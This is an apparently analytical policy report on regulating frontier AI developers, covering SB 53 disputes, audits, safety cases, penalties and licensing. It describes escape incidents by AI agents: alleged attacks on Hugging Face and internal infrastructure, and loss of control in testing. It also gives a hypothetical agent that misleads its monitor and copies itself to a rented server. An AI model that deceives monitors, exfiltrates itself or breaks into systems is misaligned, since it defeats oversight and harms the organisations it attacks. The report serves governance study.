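The February accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated as High risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said the rating required safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work alone for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. OpenAI admitted that its framework was "ambiguous" on the point, and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy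 and relied on proxies.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found them unambiguous. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

Better testing might show whether the model could work alone for long periods, but it would not settle what the framework meant. In contract disputes, courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that drafted it, and a legislature could tell them to interpret safety frameworks the same way. Companies would then have a reason to write their frameworks clearly before a release instead of explaining what they meant afterwards.

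The September accusation concerned the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May and uses alongside the Preparedness Framework. The Governance Framework sorts severe risks into four categories, with up to three tiers in each: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year. According to the article, OpenAI had assigned no tiers in its reports on the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, stressed that OpenAI had been free to choose its own rules and only had to follow them.

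OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices matched the requirements of particular laws.

The framework commits OpenAI to less than the accusation suggests. It says the company estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It promises to publish details of the company's assessments when a model launches, but not specifically the risk tier. It also describes OpenAI's work on manipulation, and most of its tiers for loss of control, as exploratory.

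The missing label hardly matters for cyber offence because Tier 3 has almost the same definition as the Critical level of the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI had publicly rated Astra as Critical. It matters more for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that risk. SB 53 separately requires large developers to summarise at release their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the risk of a model evading its developer's control. OpenAI could argue that the alignment tests in Astra's system card are such a summary. It has a reasonable case on the tiers and a weaker one on loss of control, but only the Attorney General or a court can settle the matter.

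The state's lawsuit of 16 November instead claims public nuisance and unfair competition. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the Attorney General's office also says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about such incidents.

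These too are allegations. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman replied that every major AI lab had identified the same problem, and that the company had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. If the state's approach succeeds, the state could hold a company to its public statements, including those the company left out of its legal framework.

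### An audit from scope to publication

The Midas Project had to work from published documents. An auditor could have asked OpenAI whether it had assigned the tiers internally, and checked the answer against the company's records.

Suppose Northgate, the invented developer, hires an auditor under the Illinois law to examine its conduct in 2028. They begin by agreeing on the scope, meaning the period, models and requirements the audit will cover. If the scope included only released models, for example, the auditor would learn nothing about one that engineers had been using internally for three months. According to Mondaq's summary of the Act, the report must evaluate "substantial compliance" with the law and assess the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to produce compliance. Because the Act also requires Northgate to follow its own framework, the auditor has to check that too.

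An auditor needs access to logs, records, computer systems and staff. In a letter of 9 September 2026, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) told OpenAI's chief executive that it was troubled by reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of its agents' failures. The allegation is unproven, but any auditor could have its access restricted. Financial auditors have a good remedy when a company withholds something important enough. They can refuse to give an opinion, and investors notice.

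The auditor tests samples, since nobody can read a year's worth of logs. Suppose Northgate's framework promises that two people will approve every transfer of unreleased weights. The company made 400 transfers in 2028, and the auditor picks 60 at random. If 20 of the 400 lacked a second approval, the sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only one transfer lacked it, the chance is 60 in 400, or 15%, even though that transfer may have been a theft. A sample can show that a control usually worked, but to find rare and serious events the auditor needs a targeted search, such as checking every large transfer made outside working hours.

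The auditor then gives an opinion. In a financial audit, this can be a clean opinion, a qualified one that lists exceptions, or an adverse one if the accounts are wrong. "Substantial compliance" is harder to judge because the auditor has to consider what the failures could have led to as well as how many there were. For example, a company that obtained both approvals for 380 of its 400 transfers complied 95% of the time, which would count as substantial in many industries, but a single transfer without both approvals could be enough for a theft.

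As the last step, Northgate must post a high-level summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Northgate sees the findings first and will presumably propose the redactions. The auditor could discourage excessive cuts by stating publicly whether the redacted version still fairly represents the findings. If the audit covers all of 2028, the public won't read about it until 2029, and Northgate may have replaced every model it covers by then.

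### Who has to hire an auditor

Of the three states' frontier AI laws, only Illinois's requires audits. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or within 90 days of becoming a large developer if that is later. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts of interest.

California has passed laws to support independent AI audits but, as far as is known, does not require frontier developers to commission them. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two bills that Governor Newsom has signed. SB 813 creates a framework for independent audits that can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Despite its headline, the article mentions no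 developer that must commission an audit. A future audit requirement could still refer to these laws, and in the meantime they may make it harder for unqualified consultants to pose as auditors.

President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord has wider reach but no legal force. According to an Associated Press report, the companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an external auditor and set up a board committee. The accord will probably produce audits more than a year before Illinois does, but a signatory that dismissed its auditor after a bad report would break no law.

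| | Illinois | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 if they are large | No such duty reported | They have promised to, but no law requires it |
| What does the auditor check? | Compliance with the Act, including the company's own framework, and internal controls | Compliance with state law | Internal controls |
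| What protects independence? | A ban on financial conflicts | A register and standards for auditors | The company's choice of auditor |

An audit could mean two weeks of reading documents or a year inside the company. Accountants distinguish limited assurance, where the auditor reports finding no sign of a problem, from reasonable assurance, where the auditor has done enough work to say that the accounts are right. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a similar distinction with four AI Assurance Levels. They range from a time-limited examination of particular systems to continuous verification strong enough to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive the auditor. The paper treats the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next one up as a near-term goal for the most advanced, because the methods for the top two don't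 yet exist. If a law specified a level, the public would know how much to rely on an audit.

Even the lower levels need people and methods that are in short supply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's policy proposals, says that third-party audits depend on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that do not yet exist and will probably take years to build. Illinois has given itself about a year and a half from signing its law to have them in place.

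Better auditors won't help much if the standards remain undemanding. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its Frontier Compliance Framework, because the company wrote it to be easy to pass. In accounting, a specialist nonprofit overseen by a federal regulator writes the standards, rather than the companies being audited. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, has defended SB 53's lack of prescriptions, arguing that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to set good standards. Gallagher largely accepts this about legislators but not about companies. He prefers a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government would set the outcomes it wanted and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. This system would need careful supervision, since developers would prefer the most lenient body.

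### Making the developer prove its case

In an ordinary audit, a company passes if the assessor finds no breaches. A safety case instead puts the burden of proof on the developer, which must present a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough for a stated use. The reviewer can reject the argument if any part is weak.

The main claim in a safety case for an AI agent that writes software inside the company might be that the agent will not cause a catastrophe over the next six months. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several kinds of argument that could support such a claim. The developer may argue that the model is incapable of doing the harm, that controls such as monitoring would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. Each argument rests on narrower claims, which rest on evidence. If the developer relies on monitoring, it has to show that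 the monitor covers everything the agent does and catches deliberate attempts at sabotage. A company that had never tested its monitor could pass an audit against a vague framework, but any competent reviewer would notice the gap in its safety case.

Safety cases suit a field without settled standards because a reviewer can assess one without a list of required measures. The Model Report under the EU's Code of Practice must already contain a similar argument. But a company can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to agree, so the regulator still has to act to stop a release backed by a poor argument.

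A safety case is only as reliable as its weakest assumption. If S is the event that the argument is sound, the chance of harm is:

P(harm) = P(harm | S) × P(S) + P(harm | not S) × P(not S)

Suppose a developer calculates a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster. If there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious error, and a 1% chance of disaster if it does, the total chance is about 11 in 100,000, or 11 times the developer's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A reviewer should therefore spend more time looking for errors in the argument than considering the low probability it produces.

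The companies that write safety cases also tend to start by assuming that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, and that the people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved, and an independent adviser had signed off on the work. AI developers have no such decades-long record, but pressure to meet launch dates could bias their safety cases in the same way.

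### The auditors of Gujarat

A reviewer paid by the company under review may be lenient, whether the task is to review a safety case or to check a list of rules. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from factories in western India.

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement over two years. They took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half of them to the new system, which changed several things at once:

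- The regulator's scheme assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant had no hold over their income.
- Independent engineers returned to some of the plants, without warning the auditor, and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the engineers.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the engineers found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied.

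Pollution itself also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The drop was modest, but it is much better evidence than higher scores on the auditors' own reports would have been. Because the researchers assigned the plants at random, differences between the plants can't easily explain the drop. The study doesn't show which change mattered most, since the plants got all the changes at once.

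None of the AI audit schemes appears to include random assignment, central payment or repeat checks. Illinois and the accord both leave developers to hire their own auditors. A ban on financial conflicts may stop an auditor from owning shares in the developer, but it doesn't remove the largest conflict, the auditor's hope of being hired again next year. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so losing one as a client could cost a specialist firm a large part of its income. California's independence standards may limit this conflict, but nothing reported about them includes any of the three features.

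Central payment would be the easiest to copy. New York already charges large developers to cover the cost of its registration scheme, and a state could collect audit fees the same way. Random assignment is harder because there are so few qualified auditors, and some have worked for the companies they would examine. But even a random choice among three acceptable firms, which could be drawn from California's register, would weaken auditors' incentive to write favorable reports in order to be rehired.

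Repeat checks would work only partly for AI safety standards. Two engineers who measure emissions from the same chimney on the same day should get similar numbers, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a company's safeguards are "appropriate". An agency could still pull 20 of the auditor's 60 transfer records and see whether they match what the auditor reported. A second person can check compliance with a specific rule, which is another reason to write at least some requirements that way.

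In Gujarat, the plants that polluted most made most of the reductions. They also had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator could order a plant to close and have its water and electricity cut off, and usually reserved these penalties for the worst cases.

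## Penalties, court orders and licences

Gujarat's regulator could close a polluting plant and have its electricity cut off. A large frontier developer that violates SB 53 faces a much lighter penalty, which the law firm O'Melveny puts at up to $1 million per violation, enforceable by California's Attorney General. Whether a fine of that size changes a company's behaviour depends on what the company gains by breaking the law and how likely it is to have to pay.

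### When a fine deters

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated lawbreaking as a gamble. Let G be the gain from non-compliance, F the penalty, and p the probability that the company ends up paying it. A company that cares only about money will comply if:

p × F > G

The probability is usually well below 1, because a regulator has to notice the breach, bring a case and win it.

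Anthropic's accounts suggest how large G can be. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33 billion, and Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) puts the first half at $16.3 billion. That leaves about $16.7 billion for the third quarter, an annual rate of about $67 billion.

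If a hypothetical developer had annual revenue of $65 billion and a new model raised it by 1%, the model would add $650 million a year, or about $1.8 million a day. California's maximum fine for one violation equals less than 14 hours of that added revenue.

Suppose the developer can gain about $53 million by launching 30 days earlier, but only if it skips a risk assessment that its own framework requires. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. If it had a one in five chance of having to pay, the fine would need to exceed $267 million to deter it.

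The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. With turnover of $65 billion, the developer would face a maximum fine of $1.95 billion, which would deter it if the chance of paying it was above 2.7%.

These figures are illustrative and treat revenue as profit, though serving customers costs money and a delay only postpones some sales. Even if just a third of the revenue were a real gain, skipping the assessment would still be worth about 18 times California's fine. The gain could also be larger, since the newer annual rate reported in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) would make the same launch worth $2.2 million a day.

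The EU's fine deters a very fast-growing company less, because the Act bases it on turnover in the previous financial year. According to Mint, Anthropic's nine-month revenue was up 1,206%, which puts revenue for the same months of 2025 at about $2.5 billion. If the invented developer had turned over $5 billion the previous year, the maximum fine would be $150 million, and the chance of paying would have to exceed 36%. A slow investigation would partly correct this, since the fine would be based on a later year's turnover.

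A fixed fine has the opposite problem of falling hardest on smaller companies. Northgate, the invented developer with $2 billion in annual revenue, would earn about $55,000 a day from a launch that raised its revenue by 1%, so a $1 million fine would cancel about 18 days of that gain.

### What else the company stands to lose

The maximum penalty under SB 53 depends on how a court counts violations, because the law doesn't specify whether a report published 30 days late is one violation or 30. Thirty violations would raise the maximum to $30 million, still less than the $53 million gain. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version its legislature first passed.

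Under other laws, small penalties per violation can add up to a large total. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 per violation, but the courts counted individual brochures and other communications, which produced more than 240,000 violations. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could face very large penalties for a false safety claim that reached millions of customers.

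Damage to a company's reputation may cost more than any fine. Cyprus Mail reports that some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, so a scandal that reduced its value by 0.1% would cost shareholders $1.5 billion. But the same investors had valued it at roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, before they saw some of its finances. Executives may hardly notice the effect of a safety violation among swings that large. Customers may also stay if they think every rival has the same problem.

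A lawsuit also exposes a company to discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. Emails about a rushed launch could then reach newspapers, other regulators and private plaintiffs. Tobacco companies' internal research became public in the 1990s largely because lawsuits forced them to hand over millions of pages. The prospect of discovery gives a company reason to behave better but also to put less in writing.

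Shareholders pay a corporate fine, while the executives who chose to launch early may keep their bonuses. Personal liability would expose those executives to penalties too. American executives who knowingly certify false financial reports can go to prison, but no frontier AI law requires anyone to certify a transparency report in the same way. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, names Sam Altman as a defendant alongside several OpenAI companies. That suit concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, especially children, but it shows that a state can use ordinary law to sue a chief executive.

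A company facing larger penalties will try harder to hide its breaches. If doubling the fine halves the chance of detection, the expected penalty stays the same. Fines therefore work best alongside independent checks that the company cannot easily defeat.

### Who can stop a model

Fines punish a company afterwards. The powers to act earlier are few:

| Authority | Largest fine | Can it stop a training run? | Can it stop a release? |
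|---|---|---|---|
| California, under SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No | No |
| New York | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Only if a large developer has no current disclosure statement | Same |
| European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | No clear power | It can restrict or withdraw a model on the EU market; its power before a first release is less clear |
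| US federal testing agencies | None | No | No |
| A court | Depends on the law | Yes, by injunction, if the plaintiff proves a case | Same |

New York's bar could in theory halt a training run, but only until the developer files the form.

The Commission has much broader powers. It can order a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before it orders measures against a systemic risk, an evaluation of the model must have raised a serious and substantiated concern. It may first discuss the matter with the developer and accept binding promises instead of issuing an order, and it can fine a developer that ignores an order. It has held these powers only since August 2026 and is not known to have used them against a frontier model.

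The Act doesn't require developers to get permission to release a model, and it largely excludes research and testing done before a model reaches the market. The Commission could argue that its power to restrict a model's availability includes blocking the first release, but the developer could reasonably dispute this. The Commission would find an order to halt training even harder to defend.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have given the state more enforcement power. Developers would have needed the ability to shut down every copy of a covered model under their control, and the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction. Fines for violations that caused serious harm or an imminent threat could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For the $112 million training run in the earlier example, those maximum fines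 would be about $11 million and $34 million.

Frontier developers do not currently need approval from any American or European authority before a training run or release, and a state that wants to stop one has to get a court order.

### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of the month. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says that it covered incidents arising from OpenAI's operations and models more generally. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes this as the first suit by a state over the agents' cyberattacks.

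The suit makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

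Neither claim is brought under SB 53, and the complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisance. This is understandable, because the state had already said that the breach fell outside SB 53's reporting duty, and SB 53 provides for fines on developers but not for court orders to change how they work. The state could still use a violation of SB 53 to support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets it treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice. The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If any of those policies were part of the framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow, that failure would also violate SB 53.

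Beyond the allegations about Hugging Face, the complaint says that swarms of OpenAI's experimental agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. As IBTimes UK notes, these are incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

The state also accuses OpenAI of thwarting the investigation. According to the complaint, as reported in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If this is accurate, California's attorney general could not get a full list of incidents from a company in his own state more than three months after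 the attack. A lawsuit gives him more power, since a judge can order OpenAI to produce documents and punish it for refusing.

The state wants injunctions, the return of money gained through unfair competition, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two companies, the penalties would total $400,000, or less than six hours' revenue from the hypothetical launch. Counting misled customers could make the total far higher, but an injunction would matter more. Bonta told reporters that he wanted a court to ensure that OpenAI tests and develops its models safely. Such an order could be the first to set conditions on how a frontier developer trains its models.

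OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so, which is hard to reconcile with the state's account. The company can also cite a policy it published on 16 September for disclosing such incidents. Reuters reports that the company promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain". No court has ruled on any of this.

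OpenAI's reply that every major lab has the same problem supports a rule for all labs, but it is a weak defence if the company told the public that its tests were under control when they were not. The outcome of the nuisance claim is harder to predict. California courts accepted a nuisance claim against makers of lead paint, but that case began in 2000 and did not settle until 2019.

Even a fast lawsuit is slow compared with the pace at which AI developers release models. California sued 126 days after the Hugging Face attack ended, and by then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra is dated the day after the lawsuit was filed. The state could ask for a preliminary injunction, which takes effect before trial, but it would have to show that it was likely to win.

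Private groups are suing under the same law. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations ask for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Unlike the Attorney General, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property themselves.

### Random inspections in California's workplaces

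Evidence from workplace safety suggests that an inspector's visit can reduce harm by itself, although the formula p × F suggests that small fines achieve little. California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected.

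Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that the inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close. They measured injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the logs employers keep for inspectors. This was a good choice because a visit may prompt an employer to log injuries more fully, which would make a safer workplace look more dangerous.

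Employers in both groups knew that an inspector might come, so the comparison measures what an actual visit adds, but not the effect of any care they all took because of that threat. It also does not show whether employers changed because they feared a fine or because the inspector pointed out a hazard they had overlooked.

Both mechanisms could work at an AI company. An inspector might find that a test environment can reach the internet, and the company might fix it the same day. The effect on catastrophes can't be measured, because none has happened, whereas California's workplaces had enough injuries to detect a 9% fall. A regulator could count escapes from test environments instead. Cal/OSHA's inspectors also knew what a safe machine looked like, and they had a right to enter workplaces, which SB 53 doesn't give to any agency.

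### The case for a licence

Inspections and fines let a company act first. Under licensing, the company needs permission before it acts, and the regulator can stop it without going to court.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives the economic argument for this: the threat of paying for damage deters a company less when the damage could exceed everything it owns. A company worth $1.5 trillion would lose no more in a $10 trillion disaster than in a $1.5 trillion one. According to the complaint by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its allies, Anthropic's prospectus warns that the insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. No F is large enough to deter harm on that scale, so the law has to act beforehand.

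In their 2023 paper, Anderljung and colleagues argued that an activity should require a licence only if there is evidence that it could cause large-scale harm and other forms of regulation appear inadequate. They thought licences for the models of 2023 might impose burdens out of proportion to the risk.

They distinguished a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one. To get a deployment licence, a developer would have to show that the finished model met safety standards, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. A development licence would apply earlier and could require good security for the weights, a record of incidents, and a risk assessment before each training run. It would address the risks that an unreleased model is stolen or causes harm while only the company's staff are using it.

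Licences for development are rarer than licences to sell, but the paper gives two American examples. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before test flights and must fly under restrictions. The Federal Select Agent Program requires laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to register, follow handling rules, screen for people who might misuse the material, and accept inspections.

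Both comparisons fit the Hugging Face breach quite well, since OpenAI was testing something dangerous that it had not released. But a test pilot can fly over empty desert, while an agent that reaches the internet can reach almost everyone. The government can also list dangerous pathogens by name, whereas nobody can be sure before a training run how dangerous the model will be.

The paper's first condition now looks close to met for cyberattacks, because OpenAI itself rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical. The second is harder to judge, because New York's law and Illinois's audits have yet to start and the EU has barely used its powers. A legislature could reasonably wait to see how these measures work, as long as it accepts that the models will keep improving while it waits.

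### Three objections to licensing

Licensing is slow, and a model could fall behind the frontier before a 90-day review ends. Delay also keeps useful tools from hospitals, scientists and the people who defend computer networks.

A legislature can set deadlines and pay for enough reviewers to meet them. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees in return for faster decisions, and review times fell sharply. But the deadlines may have led to worse decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter et al., 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although the FDA disputed some of the data. An AI regulator under pressure to decide within 30 days could make the same kind of mistake.

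A second objection is that licences protect the companies that already have them. Established developers can afford lawyers, know the officials and help to write the standards. Supporters can reply that a company spending more than $100 million on a training run can afford an application, and that governments could subsidise newcomers. Neither point addresses the influence of established developers. An agency that depends on OpenAI and Anthropic to define good safety practice will tend to recognise the methods those companies use. Licensing also gives governments a way to punish companies they dislike, so a refusal should come with written reasons and the right to a quick court appeal.

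The most serious objection to licensing is that nobody yet knows what a developer should have to prove. A licence based on poor tests may do harm by giving the public false confidence. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration approved Boeing's 737 MAX after leaving much of the safety review to the company's employees, and without fully understanding the software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

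This objection is much stronger against a deployment licence than against a limited development licence. Experts disagree about how to show that a model is safe for hundreds of millions of users, but they know far more about how to isolate a computer network, log access to valuable files and keep an emergency contact on duty. A licence that required only these measures could have prevented some of the failures of 2026 without asking officials to judge what a model might do. Lawmakers who want to introduce licensing should start with a licence of this kind.

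### Notice and a waiting period

A waiting period is milder than a licence. The developer notifies the regulator and may release the model after a fixed time unless the regulator objects. If officials are overworked and do nothing, the release proceeds, whereas under a licence it would stay blocked.

American law already uses mandatory waiting periods in two forms. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information, but they have to go to court to block the deal. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must also wait 30 days after filing its plans, but the FDA can put the trial on hold without going to court. The second form suits frontier AI better because a judge would struggle to assess a dangerous model in time.

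The cost of a 30-day waiting period depends on when it starts, as the release of GPT-6 Astra illustrates. OpenAI announced on 7 August that the model might be Critical. If it had filed a notice that day and waited 30 days, it could have released Astra on 6 September, three days later than it did. If the notice had to include final safeguards and OpenAI had filed on 1 September, when it judged them sufficient, the earliest release date would have been 1 October, a delay of 28 days. At $1.8 million a day, the illustrative cost of the delay is about $5 million in the first case and $50 million in the second.

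A sensible law could use both dates. The developer would send an early notice with preliminary test results so that officials could prepare. It would then send a description of the final safeguards perhaps ten days before release. A small update could be released after notice alone, unless it made the model substantially more capable. Regulators would also need the power to allow part of a release, such as access for vetted network defenders, while they examined the rest.

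A waiting period before release would do little about internal use unless the law covered that too. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, when no release was imminent. For such dangers, a regulator needs the power to order a short pause in a particular run, with a court reviewing the order within days. A mistaken order would be expensive, but a company can restart a training run from a saved checkpoint.

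### Bills in Congress

The White House's framework for testing models before release is voluntary. Making such a review compulsory would take an act of Congress.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and supply information on request, including code and model weights, and could not deploy a model unless they complied. The bill does not require models to pass the tests, so a developer that cooperated fully could still release a model that had done badly.

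The bill sets a penalty of at least $1 million for each day of violation. That minimum would be too low for the invented developer, whose launch is worth $1.8 million a day, so a court would have to set a penalty well above it.

Reuters reports that some legislators have also proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits. Such a law would extend Illinois's approach nationwide, but an audit would not stop a release unless the law also set consequences for models that fail. It is also unclear whether a federal act would replace the state laws or add to them. Congress has little time to settle this, because any bill not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

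## Whether the agencies can use what they receive

An audit or a model test can change an official's decision only if someone at the agency understands the result. In California, SB 53 requires developers to send incident reports and internal-use summaries to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which is better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes. The governor's 2026–27 budget proposed two new positions to handle these filings.

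### One report, from arrival to decision

Imagine that on a Friday evening an agent at Northgate, the invented developer, misleads the company's monitor and copies itself to a rented server. Northgate decides that this is a critical safety incident and reports it to California. Dealing with the report properly takes six steps:

| Step | Staff and skills | Security clearance | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
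| Intake | A duty officer, day and night | None | A secure portal |
| Triage | An AI engineer and a cyber incident responder, on call | Useful if a foreign state may be involved | A secure workstation |
| Technical reading | Engineers who can read agents' logs, and sometimes a biologist or chemist | Needed for classified test results | Access to the model, or chips to run it |
| Follow-up questions | The same engineers and a lawyer | As for technical reading | None |
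| Sharing | A lawyer and a liaison officer | Needed for federal intelligence | Encrypted links to other agencies |
| Decision | A senior official with legal authority | Often needed | None |

Cal OES seems well placed to receive reports. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal for both kinds of report, and the centre is the state's hub for cyber threat intelligence, according to the Governor of California (2026). Staffing one desk around the clock takes about five full-time people, but Cal OES already runs a 24-hour warning centre.

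Triage is harder because the form is so short. Under the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, a report gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The duty officer may not learn whether the copy is still running, whether Northgate can switch it off, or whether other developers' monitors have the same flaw. Officials should use this information to decide which reports to read first, and Cal OES could at least add optional questions about it to the form.

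Ziosi and her co-authors raise the question of triage. They also want the state to strengthen its network of evaluators and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research. That prospect makes triage more urgent, because a fault in an automated research project could spread to the next model while the report is still waiting to be read.

The technical reading needs relatively little computing. Renting 64 chips for two weeks to rerun the incident would cost about $43,000 at an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour. But Cal OES doesn't have Northgate's model, and SB 53 doesn't entitle it to a copy. The law also doesn't require Northgate to answer follow-up questions. The company "may" file an amended report if it learns more, but otherwise Cal OES has to rely on goodwill or ask the Attorney General for a subpoena.

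Cal OES and the Attorney General can send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. They must first strongly consider any risks to trade secrets and security. The list doesn't include the owner of the rented server, who may be best placed to switch the agent off. Federal agencies can't discuss classified intelligence in return unless the California official has a federal clearance. Cal OES oversees the state's threat assessment system, so it probably has some cleared staff, though they may not be the ones who understand AI.

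At the last step, Cal OES can warn people or refer the case to the Attorney General. It can't order Northgate to do anything.

### Two positions in Sacramento

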